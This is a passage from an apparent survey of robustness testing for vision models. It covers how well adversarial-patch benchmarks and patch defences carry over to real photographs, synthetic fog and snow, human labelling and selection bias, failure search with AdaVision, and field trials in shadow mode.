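An experiment on REAP's own signs isolates the effect of more realistic rendering. Leaving out the brightness adjustment but keeping the perspective transform raised attack success by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Using a cruder geometric transform made much less difference. Much of the brightness effect is probably due to a full-contrast patch in a dim photograph giving a stronger signal than a printed patch could there. For someone who can make only one improvement to a simple overlay, matching the patch's brightness to the photograph is therefore the best choice.

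On the benchmark's 100-class version, the small patch raised the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed or misnamed from 4.3% to 15.4%, and the large patch raised it to 50.0%. Hingun and colleagues argue that patch attacks may be a smaller threat than people had believed. That is reasonable for small patches, but a detector that fails on half the signs is hardly safe, even if people can easily see the patch.

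The adversarially trained DINO failed on 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with the small one, so the patch seemed to help it. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to the patches used in its training. They then tried patches optimised separately for each sign, but these succeeded only 2.7% of the time on REAP-S. The detector may therefore be robust, but they say that this needs more research.

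### What the 44 pairs of photographs checked

To test how realistic their rendering was, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs of photographs. They then rendered the patch onto each photograph of the bare sign and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch.

The perspective transform placed the patch's corners about a third more accurately than shifting and scaling alone. The brightness adjustment left a typical error of 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two more complicated methods did no better, with errors of 0.113 and 0.117 at their best settings. With only 44 pairs, those differences are too small to matter.

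An error of 0.11 may be harmless, or it may remove detail that the attack depends on. The pixel comparison doesn't show which, because it measured appearance, not whether printed patches fooled a detector as often as rendered ones. REAP is probably a better guide to real attacks than the drawn signs, but the photographs don't show how accurate its success rates are.

### Moving the camera through a reconstructed scene

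REAP shows each sign in a single photograph, but a driver approaching a sign sees it from many positions. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs the scene in three dimensions to test a single patch from many positions.

3D Gaussian splatting starts with ordinary photographs of an object from different sides and represents the scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs' positions, sizes, colours and opacity until pictures rendered from the cloud match the photographs. It can then render the scene from viewpoints not in the photographs.

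Next, they choose one view, make a patch for it with an existing attack method, and add the patch to the cloud. Many arrangements of blobs look correct from a single view. The patch could float a few centimetres in front of the sign, for example, and look wrong only from the side. To prevent this, the software fits a plane to the object's visible surface, places new blobs on the plane and limits how far each can move. It also penalises changes outside the patch, both in the chosen view and in others.

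The patch then stays fixed while the virtual camera moves. If θ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings, and S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the result is a set of conditions:

E = {θ : S(θ) = 1}

Yuan and Zhang call E the operational envelope. A map of E shows whether a patch works only from directly in front or from most of the road, which a single success rate may not show.

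Their paper also compares AdvScene with earlier benchmarks and describes REAP as a collection of real captures. REAP's street scenes are real, but software draws the patches on them, as an appendix to the same paper acknowledges. APRICOT, the other benchmark in that category, does consist of real captures, about 1,000 photographs of printed patches.

### Comparing success rates in photographs and renderings

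Yuan and Zhang's check compares attack success in photographs and renderings, unlike the REAP check. They used seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder, with an average of about 305 images each. They printed each patch, attached it to the object and photographed the object from many positions. For every photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstructed scene from there. A vision transformer classified both pictures, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong answer the patch was designed to produce.

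Another test used a digital overlay, which reshaped the flat patch to match the camera position and pasted it onto a rendering of the clean scene. Any faults in the reconstruction therefore affect the overlay results, and an overlay on real photographs might do better or worse.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
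| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Both methods look good in the bottom row, where Yuan and Zhang score them by consistency, which is 100% minus the difference between the rendered and photographed success rates. AdvScene scores 99.30% and the overlay 93.54%.

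These scores are a poor guide to accuracy under particular conditions, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The overlay's success rate was too low in six of the eight groups and far too high in the other two, so its average was only 6.46 points too high. The average absolute error, with each group weighted equally, was 19.0 points for the overlay and 6.3 for AdvScene.

Errors can cancel within a group too. If the printed patch works in 50 of 100 photographs and the rendered patch works only in the other 50, both success rates are 50% and the consistency is 100%, although the two disagree about every picture. Yuan and Zhang had matched each photograph with a rendering, so the share of pairs with the same outcome would have been a more demanding measure.

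The largest error came from close, sideways views. Within 1 m and at angles beyond 45 degrees, the printed patch worked only 0.19% of the time, while the overlay worked 59.85% of the time. Yuan and Zhang think the overlay kept too much of the patch's frontal appearance. A rate of 0.19% requires at least about 500 photographs, so a small sample doesn't explain the gap, although many of those photographs show the same few objects from similar positions.

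That group accounts for much of AdvScene's advantage. Without it, the average error is 13.1 points for the overlay and 7.2 for AdvScene. The overlay was closer to the photographs in three groups, including both groups beyond 3 m.

At 1 to 3 m, the printed patch did best at angles beyond 45 degrees, with a success rate of 66.89%, so the data don't support a general rule that patches fail when seen from the side. Distance may not be the only reason the results differ at closer range, because the mix of objects may also differ between groups. A test that varied angle at only one distance could have suggested either that patches fail from the side or that they work well there, depending on the distance.

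### How far the AdvScene results reach

AdvScene overestimated attack success by 17 and 15 points in the two groups beyond 3 m. Yuan and Zhang suspect that errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. They therefore rely mainly on the results for short and medium distances.

This is a serious limit for road signs. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 3 m in about a fifth of a second, so its camera captures most frames of a sign from farther away. Yuan and Zhang then mapped patches in 28 driving scenes from Waymo's public dataset, using two object detectors. Their physical check included no detectors and was least accurate at the distances that matter most on a road. The driving maps can help suggest which positions to photograph, but they can't replace the photographs.

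The check also covers only seven objects and one classifier. Yuan and Zhang found in their own renderings that the same patch can affect two models differently, so close agreement for one transformer may not hold for another model. They also did not vary light, weather or motion blur, and REAP's results suggest that light is an important omission.

For the larger experiments, Yuan and Zhang varied nine camera settings, such as distance, tilt and zoom, at 91 values each and rendered three versions of each value, for a total of 2,457 views per scene. Attack success was usually highest near the view the patch was made for and fell as the camera moved away. Rotating the picture about its centre mattered less because the patch kept its size and shape. These sweeps change one setting at a time, so they would miss some interactions between settings, such as the one in the table, where the effect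 of a steep angle depended on distance.

A model may fail on a small, tilted sign even without a patch. Yuan and Zhang also correct for this by reporting attack gain, the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it, and any patch test could do the same. If a detector misses 50% of patched signs and 30% of clean ones from the same positions, the gain is 20 percentage points.

### Controlled tests with real patches

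If a person's posture changes slightly between photographs of different physical patches, that change may affect the detector more than the change of patch. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, avoided this problem by using life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and showing the patches on a flat screen, so they could switch patches without moving anything else.

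They filmed six cut-outs in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The camera was 2 to 9 m away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below. For each frame, they recorded the detector's highest score for a person, then averaged the scores for each patch. They repeated the test with a black screen and with random noise.

The detector's score tended to fall with distance even in the controls, when the screen showed only black or noise, so without them some of that fall would have looked like an effect of the patch. The optimised patches generally became less effective with distance, but the results often jumped from one position to the next. The patches also tended to work best from the front, with many exceptions. Bagley and colleagues suggest that the camera and the surrounding light may explain some of this. A test at only two or three positions could easily have included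 a peak or missed one.

Displaying patches on a screen makes comparisons between them fairer, but a screen produces its own light, so a patch on it doesn't darken with the room as a printed sticker would. Testing how well printed patches work at dusk still requires printing them.

The study also provides some evidence about how digital results carry over to physical tests. Bagley and colleagues optimised the patches on one detector, YOLOv2. In digital tests, the patches also cut the average precision of a newer detector, YOLOv5n, from 100% to between 27% and 35%. (The clean score is 100% by construction, because the researchers treated each detector's own output on clean images as correct.) They then tested physical patches on detectors they hadn't used for the optimisation, but they write that the results were not good enough to report. Those weak results would have been among the most useful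 in the paper for judging the risk from real patches.

Other papers report no physical success rates. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, claim high attack success in real scenes. They support this with example pictures but don't report how many trials they ran or how many succeeded. Pictures can show that a patch worked at least once, but estimating how often it works requires the number of attempts, the conditions of each and the results for the same scenes without the patch.

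### Defences that work on edited images

A defence against patches can also do worse on photographs than on edited images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences, most of which look for a patch in the image and remove it before the detector runs. They made 94,000 test images by pasting 94 patches onto photographs of people.

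Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.74%. The three best defences raised it to 76.53% (NutNet), 76.12% (PAD) and 75.94% (NAPGuard).

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 of the patches with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, under five levels of light and from a wide range of angles. Defences that had done well on edited images generally did well again, except PAD, which fell behind many of the others. PAD still found the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too, so the detector could not find them.

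Tests with pasted patches had barely revealed this fault. A tester could easily check for it by running the defence on ordinary, patch-free photographs from the intended camera and counting how many people disappear. Even without this fault, PAD's speed would have been a problem, since it needed about 30 seconds per image.

The physical test produced 540 frames, or 18 for each patch. Five light levels and three distances make 15 combinations at each angle, so the test can't have covered most combinations for every patch. The test is good evidence that PAD has a problem with real photographs, but weaker evidence about the exact ranking of the other defences.

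The attacks grew weaker as the light got brighter, whereas in REAP, dimming the patch weakened the attack. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues changed the light on the whole scene, including the person, while the REAP experiment changed only the patch within a finished photograph. Brighter light may help a detector detect the person more than it strengthens the patch's effect.

### Rendered and generated changes to the whole image

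Similar methods can make whole-image edits more realistic. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance to each part of a scene when they add effects such as fog and focus blur. A standard formula for fog shows why distance matters:

I = J * t + A * (1 − t), with t = exp(−kd)

J is the clear colour of a pixel, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance and k is the density of the fog. If k is 0.02 per metre, a car 10 m away keeps 82% of its contrast and a car 100 m away keeps 14%. A flat layer of fog would hide both cars equally, which may be one reason synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog so poorly in the driving study by Agnihotri and colleagues. Adding depth removes that fault, but testing whether it improves the prediction requires real foggy photographs.

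Snow is harder to simulate with a formula because it settles on objects and changes their outlines. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used a diffusion model instead, a program that generates pictures from text. For each class of object and each type of change, they trained a small set of adjustments to the model's internal numbers:

θ* = θ + s * θ_change

θ is the original numbers, θ_change is the learned adjustments, and s is the strength of the change. As s increases, a picture of an object gradually becomes a similar picture with more snow. The benchmark has 14 changes of weather or artistic style, each at five strengths.

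Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on these images and found that the ranking depended on both the type of change and its strength, so a benchmark with only one level of snow would have missed some of the changes in ranking. They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. Two models with the same average accuracy can have different failure points, which is useful to know if light snow is common and deep snow is rare. However, a model that fails at one strength may recover at a higher one, as happened with glass blur in *VLM-RobustBench*, so it is safer to look at accuracy across all strengths than at the failure point alone.

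An image generator may change the object into something else, a problem that pasted patches mostly avoid. The label is then incorrect, but the error is counted against the classifier. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter that removed 88% of such images and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. An earlier type of filter removed 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones. It tended to discard hard but valid images, which made the classifier look more robust than it was.

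Even the better filter leaves some incorrect labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated images no longer show the right object. The filter keeps 12 of them along with 792 good images, so about 1.5% of the final set is mislabeled. This is a large problem when comparing models that differ by only 1 point, though it matters little when the difference is 10 points.

A more basic worry is that models may treat generated and real images differently even when people can't see why. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) investigated an extreme case, using four image generators to make 32,200 counterparts of real ImageNet photographs. It showed that a classifier can misclassify no more than 0.5% of the generated images but 99.25% of the real ones.

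The task had only two classes, so a classifier that is almost always wrong on real images must be switching its answers in response to some difference between real and generated pictures. The researchers' theory explains why a good score on generated images can't rule this out. If the generator never produces some kinds of real image, its test set doesn't constrain the model's answers on them. Making the generated images more similar to real ones doesn't solve the problem if the model can still change its answer abruptly between them. A guarantee requires further assumptions, such as a limit on how much the model's output can change between similar images.

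Odunlami and colleagues built that classifier to show what is possible. When they trained a range of models in the ordinary way, errors on generated and real images were positively correlated. Generated images can therefore still help to compare ordinary models roughly, as long as the scores are checked against standard accuracy, like any other synthetic score. They are least reliable for a model trained or selected using images from the same generator, because it may have learned features that real photographs lack.

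## Using people to collect, check and search for test images

A human-in-the-loop evaluation can use people for five jobs: photographing objects under controlled variation, such as a sign behind a real branch; checking labels, for instance when a generated picture no longer shows its object; judging whether edits look real; setting a human baseline; and searching for failures, including hazards missing from the list of edits. Each job has different costs and can bias the result differently.

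### Photographing controlled variations

In most photo collections, chairs stand upright on floors and teapots sit on tables, so a model can use the floor or the table as a clue to what the object is. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues weakened these clues in *ObjectNet* by randomising each object's background, rotation and camera viewpoint. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, took the photographs with a phone app. The collection has 50,000 images in 313 classes. It is only a test set, and its licence forbids fine-tuning models on it.

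Because the three factors vary independently, a tester can compare viewpoints without also comparing different rooms. But the combinations are random and can be unusual, such as a chair rotated onto its side, so average accuracy on ObjectNet doesn't estimate accuracy in ordinary homes. The researchers didn't intend it to, and TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes them as wanting to test specific manipulations rather than collect images that are difficult for arbitrary reasons.

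Workers can photograph only what they have and can move. Borji notes that ObjectNet therefore consists of common indoor objects that are not very large, very small, fragile or dangerous. Nobody could collect images of road signs this way. The workers' habits can also restore some of the regularity that randomising removes. Almost all the networks Borji tested did best on safety pins, and he found that these photographs usually show a single pin in someone's hand, perhaps always at about the same distance.

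The main drawback is that every photograph needs a person who has the object. Borji counted an average of 164 images for each of the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and only 55 for dish drying racks. The overall score is still precise, but scores for single classes are rough. If a model gets half the images in a class right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for a class of average size and 13 for dish drying racks.

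*ObjectNet* reported that models did 40–45% worse on its images than on other benchmarks. Borji objected that the researchers had run the models on whole, cluttered scenes, although ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 images and ran the models on the boxes alone, which gave accuracies 10–15 points above the published ones. The boxes scored 20–30 points higher than whole images run through his own code. This second comparison is fairer because both scores come from the same code. His whole-image scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he didn't also run the models on altered copies of each image.

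If the reported drop is in percentage points, roughly 25 to 35 points of it remain with Borji's boxes. Even adding 25 points to the best published result would not close the gap, so clutter explains only part of the drop. Borji's newest network dates from 2019, so these figures don't show how current models do on ObjectNet.

A box drawn by a person also gives the model the object's location, which a camera in use would not do. Borji found that the boxes also raised accuracy at every strength of image corruption. A tester who compares edited photographs with real ones should therefore crop both sets the same way, or the effect of cropping may be mistaken for a difference in robustness.

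It is unclear how many ObjectNet images are too hard for people to recognize. TechTalks says that people rarely find the objects confusing, but Borji found many hard images. He calls his own inspection somewhat anecdotal, and neither source gives a rate. Asking new people to name the object in each photograph would establish the rate and also catch wrong labels.

### Checking labels and matching difficulty

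Using people to check labels can unintentionally make a new test set harder than the old one. This happened with ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set. Every model did worse on it than on the original, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how ImageNetV2's creators had used human judgements.

ImageNet's makers collected candidate photographs from the web and asked crowd workers which ones showed the named object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Images with high selection frequencies are usually clear, and models also do better on them. The makers of ImageNetV2 therefore tried to match the selection frequencies of their images to those of the original set. They collected new candidates from Flickr, had about ten workers judge each one, and measured some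 of the original images in the same way. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, they took four of their ten new goldfish pictures from that range.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select an image. Suppose 90% of people would select any clear image and 50% would select any unclear one. The original set has already been filtered, so 900 of its 1,000 images are clear, compared with only 100 of the 1,000 new candidates, which have not been filtered.

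Exactly eight of ten workers select a clear image 19.4% of the time and an unclear one 4.4% of the time. About 174 clear images and 4 unclear ones in the original set get this score, compared with about 19 clear images and 40 unclear ones among the new candidates. The two groups appear to match because every image in them has a measured selection frequency of 0.8. However, new workers would select the images from the original set 89% of the time and the new ones only 63% of the time, because most of the new ones are unclear images that scored high by chance.

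No worker has to be careless or prejudiced for this to happen. The errors are random, but choosing images by their scores favours unclear candidates whose errors were upward, because the new pool has so many of them. Engstrom and colleagues give a formula for a simple case in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

p_new = n / (n + α + β) * p_original + (α + β) / (n + α + β) * p_candidates

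Here n is the number of workers per image, each p is a distribution of true selection frequencies, and α and β set the shape of the curves. If α and β are both 2, ten workers produce a set that is 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the share like the unfiltered candidates falls to 9%, but it never reaches zero, however many workers are used.

To see whether this had happened in practice, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was originally 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2. The new averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, so ImageNetV2 went from slightly ahead to 4.5 points behind. They had also changed the pay and entry requirements for workers, which may explain why both figures rose. However, they found signs of the same bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers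 per image instead of ten, the drop in model accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

They then estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNetV2 if its images were as clear as ImageNet's:

| Method | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting the images by their new selection frequencies | 5.7 points |
| Also correcting for having only 40 workers | 4.6 points |
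| Modelling the workers' random errors directly | 3.6 points |

The last estimate has a margin of error of 1.5 points and depends on the chosen model of the errors, but all three corrections remove at least half the drop. The rest of the drop could include more bias of this kind, since the calculation does not account for some workers selecting more images than others. It could also be a real effect of the new photographs.

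The errors behind the original 11.7-point gap were real errors on real photographs, so they may still matter to someone who expects to use a model on unclear pictures. But they are poor evidence that models fail on new pictures as clear as the old ones. The correction matters less when ImageNetV2 is used to compare models, because the corrected accuracies on the two sets still follow a straight line.

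The same problem can occur in a patch test. Suppose a tester asks five people to rate how readable each sign is, then pairs edited signs with real occluded signs that received the same rating. If the real signs are less readable on average, the chosen ones will tend to be those that the raters overestimated, and the model will seem worse at handling real occlusion than it is. A second group of raters should judge the pairs before the tester compares the model's scores on them. The original ratings can't reveal the problem because their errors affected which images were chosen.

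This checking isn't very expensive. Engstrom and colleagues paid 20 or 23 cents (the paper gives both figures) for each grid of 48 images, 20 of which came from the two test sets. At those rates, collecting 40 judgements of one grid for each of 1,000 classes would cost $8,000 or $9,200 before fees. Six images in every grid showed the wrong object, to catch people who weren't paying attention, and data cleaning removed about 10% of the judgements.

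### Judging whether an edit looks real

Some researchers ask people whether an edited picture looks natural. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counts a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people judge that it blends into the scene without unnatural colours. This rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to repeat, but the paper doesn't report the ratings or say who the raters were, so readers can't tell how easily the patches passed.

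A pass from ten raters is also weak evidence about what most people would think. A patch that half of all people would accept passes 5.5% of the time. If a researcher makes twenty such patches, the chance that at least one passes is 68%. The researcher should therefore report how many patches the raters saw, and have new people judge the ones that passed. Mixing in unedited photographs would also help, because people who suspect an edit may reject ordinary pictures.

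Even perfect agreement among raters wouldn't show that an edit affects a model as the real change would, since a model can react to details that people barely notice. In an extreme example, Kazoom and colleagues trained a generator to keep each patch close to an ordinary image while making a model give a chosen wrong answer. They report success rates above 99% on six networks, using patches that covered about 8% of the picture and were placed where another network was most sensitive. An ordinary object of the same size would be very unlikely to have that effect, even if it looked much like the patch.

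An obvious fake can also be the better test, as plain boxes were in the ranking comparison by Kassaw and colleagues.

Realism ratings are useful when the question is about human perception, such as whether a driver would notice a sticker on a sign. They can also filter out edits with floating objects or impossible shadows. They can't replace a comparison of failure rates like the one Yuan and Zhang made with printed patches. Kazoom and colleagues leave physical tests to future work.

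### Setting a human standard

A model may fail on an occluded object because it handles occlusion badly or because too little of the object remains visible. Comparing the model with people helps to separate these explanations. If people still recognise the object, the image contains enough information and the model failed to use it.

Kassaw and colleagues selected 552 images of real occlusions from their dataset, eight for each class at each level of occlusion. Each of twenty people labelled 200 images in about an hour, so about seven people saw each image. They answered increasingly specific questions, such as whether the picture showed an animal, instead of choosing from a list of 23 names. A cross in the middle of the screen reminded them that the object was usually near the centre.

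| | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT with CutMix | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

Swin with Mixup came within 3 points of people at every level. (The gaps under occlusion are about 3 and 3.5 points in the paper's text, but 2.5 and 2.8 in its table.) Each level had 184 images, so a gap of 2.8 points is about five images. That is too few to show that people do better than the best model under ordinary occlusion, although their lead over ResNet-50 is clear.

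Several choices affect the human score. Kassaw and colleagues removed the two people who did worst relative to others on the same images, which raised the average. They also removed blurred and small pictures, choosing limits so that the best models would get about 90% right without occlusion. This isolates the effect of occlusion, but the results may not hold for distant or blurred objects. Not knowing the finer classes doesn't seem to have lowered people's scores much, because the gap changed little when the researchers merged classes such as parrot and poultry into "bird".

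The average person's performance is not an upper limit for models either. Kassaw and colleagues use people as a stand-in for the best possible model, but on LAION-C's stickers and shapes the best model beat every person tested. If people can do a task, it is possible, but a task they fail at may be possible too.

#### Diffuse occlusion

Kassaw and colleagues use the term "diffuse occlusion" for cases where something like a fence or a bush covers an object in many small pieces. They measure diffuseness as the average share of a covered pixel's neighbours that are uncovered. To test its effect, they drew solid grey boxes, grids and slanting lines over clear images and again compared Swin with people.

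With solid boxes, people and Swin did about equally well at high levels of cover. With grids and slanting lines, people had a much larger lead, and the researchers put the difference between boxes and lines at about 9 points at the highest level. In another test, they covered the image with small squares. Squares up to 4 pixels wide hurt Swin much more than they hurt people, but there was little difference between the two with squares 16 pixels wide.

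Kassaw and colleagues suspect that pieces smaller than a transformer's tiles damage almost every tile. The scattered dots in the CLIP study by van Woerden and colleagues may have done the same. Swin's tiles are typically 4 pixels wide, which fits the result.

The human evidence is limited because each of the two tests used only five people, who labelled 50 images each. If the 250 images in the first test were spread evenly over three kinds of occluder and four levels of cover, each combination had about 21 images, and a single answer would change the human score by about 5 points. The direction of the gap is believable because the two tests agree, but its size is uncertain. Software drew all of these occluders, so a tester concerned about fences still needs photographs of real ones.

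#### Tolerances based on human performance

Comparing models with people can also help set how strong an edit should be. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They measured how much change people tolerate and used the results to define a requirement that software can check.

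They first put different edits on a common scale:

Δ = 1 − VIF

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how well an edited image preserves the visual information in the original, with 1 meaning no loss. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the picture, count as Δ = 0. About 2,000 crowd workers saw original and edited pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of edit, with 1,000 pairs of images for each kind and five people judging each image. The tolerance for each kind of edit is the Δ at which human accuracy drops by a statistically significant amount.

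For artificial frost on ImageNet photographs, the tolerance was 0.84, so the model must be at least as accurate on frosted images with Δ up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement is that the model keeps the same answer, right or wrong, so checking it needs no correct labels.

The tolerances depend on the images used. On the small images of CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, the tolerance was 0.61 rather than 0.84 for frost and 0.60 rather than 0.94 for JPEG compression, so Hu and colleagues say that a new kind of image needs a new experiment. If too few people take part, a real fall in human accuracy may not reach statistical significance. The tolerance is then set too high, and the model has to handle images that people struggle with.

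None of the 13 models Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but their rule is strict. A model passes only if its estimated drop in accuracy, plus 1.645 standard errors, is zero or less, so a model whose accuracy truly didn't change would pass only 5% of the time. In the published comparisons, the models trained on ImageNet lost 0.1 to 0.5 points of accuracy, while those trained on CIFAR-10 lost 0.8 to 8 points.

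Allowing a small loss would make the check more useful. For ResNet-50 under noise, the estimated drop was 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61, so the upper limit is 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 points. The network would fail if the tester allowed a loss of 1 point but pass if the tester allowed 2.

VIF suits noise, blur and changes in brightness, but not a pasted object, so a patch test needs another scale. The tester could show people road signs with different fractions covered and find the fraction at which people begin to make more errors. The short viewing time is meant to make the comparison with a network fair, but a driver can look for longer and would probably cope with more of the sign covered. The human limit also doesn't settle what is safe, because a car still has to respond sensibly to a sign that no person could read.

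### Searching for failures

All the jobs so far begin with a change that someone has already chosen. People can also look for changes that nobody has thought to test. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision for this purpose. It searches LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion web images with captions, using CLIP to match words with pictures:

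1. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign".
2. The tool fetches matching images and runs the model on them.
3. The user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic.
4. The tool combines the topic's text with up to three on-topic images, preferring failures, and searches for similar pictures.
5. Small classifiers, trained on the user's marks, put the likely failures first, and the user marks the new results.

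GPT-3, a language model, also suggests topics, such as conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see, and the user decides which to follow. Both the image collection and the language model could be replaced, and Gao and colleagues say an image generator could supply the pictures. A generator would bring back the risk of pictures that no longer show the right object.

Gao and colleagues tested the tool with 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Each person did one round of 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and another with a plain search that didn't learn from the marks. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve of the 40 found at least two separate weaknesses with it, compared with one person using the plain search.

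Some of the weaknesses would be hard to guess from a list of edits. A large vision transformer tended to predict a microwave whenever an image contained a kitchen countertop. Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. A tester could then imitate this real occlusion in a patch test, varying how much of the sign is covered.

Gao and colleagues also trained the transformer further on the failures, which raised its accuracy on the groups of images that users had found from 72.6% to 91.2% without lowering its overall accuracy on ImageNet. It also improved by 6 points on the same classes in five other test sets, so it had not merely memorised the examples.

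The tool is biased towards failures that its users can imagine, that exist on the web and that CLIP can find. If CLIP doesn't match the words "stop sign" to a sign buried in snow, the search may never return one. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

#### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

Suppose snow partly covers 2% of the signs a car passes. The detector misses half of those and 1% of the others, so it misses about 2% of all signs. A user who discovers the snow problem might collect 60 failures among 100 search results. That 60% overstates the miss rate on the road, because almost all the results show snow. It also overstates the miss rate for snowy signs, because the search tool kept choosing pictures that resembled earlier failures.

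To estimate the model's failure rate on snowy signs, the tester has to stop searching and write down what counts as a snowy sign. The tester then draws new photographs at random from all those that fit the description and labels every one, including those the model gets right. The failure rate will probably be lower than it looked during the search, since the tester noticed the topic partly because the model happened to fail on the first few pictures. For the same reason, the ImageNetV2 images were less clear than their scores suggested.

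Images chosen because one model failed on them, like those in ImageNet-A, also distort comparisons between models and people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used the network EfficientNet to find difficult rotations of objects, and kept 45 pictures that the network got wrong and 51 that it got right. Since the 45 failures could make networks look worse than people, the researchers also compared the two on the 51 successes alone. That reduces the bias against networks but may introduce one in their favour, because a network had already classified all of those pictures correctly. Choosing the pictures without running any model avoids both biases.

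To estimate the miss rate on the road, a tester needs a fair estimate of the miss rate on snowy signs and the share of signs that are snowy. The tester multiplies the two, then adds the same product for all other signs. The share has to come from the roads where the detector will run. Web photographs can't supply it, since people don't photograph signs in proportion to how often cars pass them.

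## Testing in the place of use

A field evaluation measures the error rate in use and can also expose faults outside the model, such as a dark examination room or a warning that users ignore. But the tester loses most of the control that makes results from edited photographs easy to interpret.

### Planning and running the test

The tester first lists the operating conditions that the result should cover: places, hours, weather, speeds, cameras and users. For the road-sign detector, these might be public roads in one country, by day and night, at up to 100 km/h. The tester also has to define what counts as a failure. One misread video frame may not matter if the car displays the right sign a moment later.

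Testers should draw sites and times at random from those conditions, because if they drive when it is convenient, they will record mostly dry weekday afternoons near the office. Rare conditions may need more than their natural share of the sample, in which case testers weight the results by how often each condition occurs. For example, rainy nights might make up 4% of driving but 20% of the test. If the detector misses 6% of signs on rainy nights and 1% otherwise, the unweighted miss rate is 2%, but the rate on the road is 0.04 × 6% + 0.96 × 1% = 1.2%.

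The system then runs in a silent trial, or shadow mode. It processes live inputs and stores its outputs, which must stay hidden from everyone who could react to them so that its mistakes do no harm. The stored record shows the error rate and how often inputs are missing, late or too poor to process, problems that don't appear in a curated set of test images.

True labels have to come from people or measurements that don't depend on the system, since an annotator who sees its answer may accept it. The labels must also cover images where the system reported nothing. Suppose it reports signs in 200 of 10,000 images, and annotators confirm 180. They then label a random 1,000 of the other 9,800 images and find signs in five. That suggests the system missed about 49 images with signs, so it found roughly 180 of 229, or 79%. Because five is a small count, the true share could be anywhere from about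 61% to 92%.

The tester shows the outputs to users only after this, and measures what happens with and without the outputs, preferably by assigning patients, days or sites at random. The result covers the model, the camera, the software around them and the people who decide what to do.

### Patched signs and four production cars

A few researchers have tested adversarial patches on commercially available cars. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, drove a production car past altered speed-limit signs and reported that the signs fooled it consistently. Testing one car doesn't show whether others have the same weakness. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading US brands.

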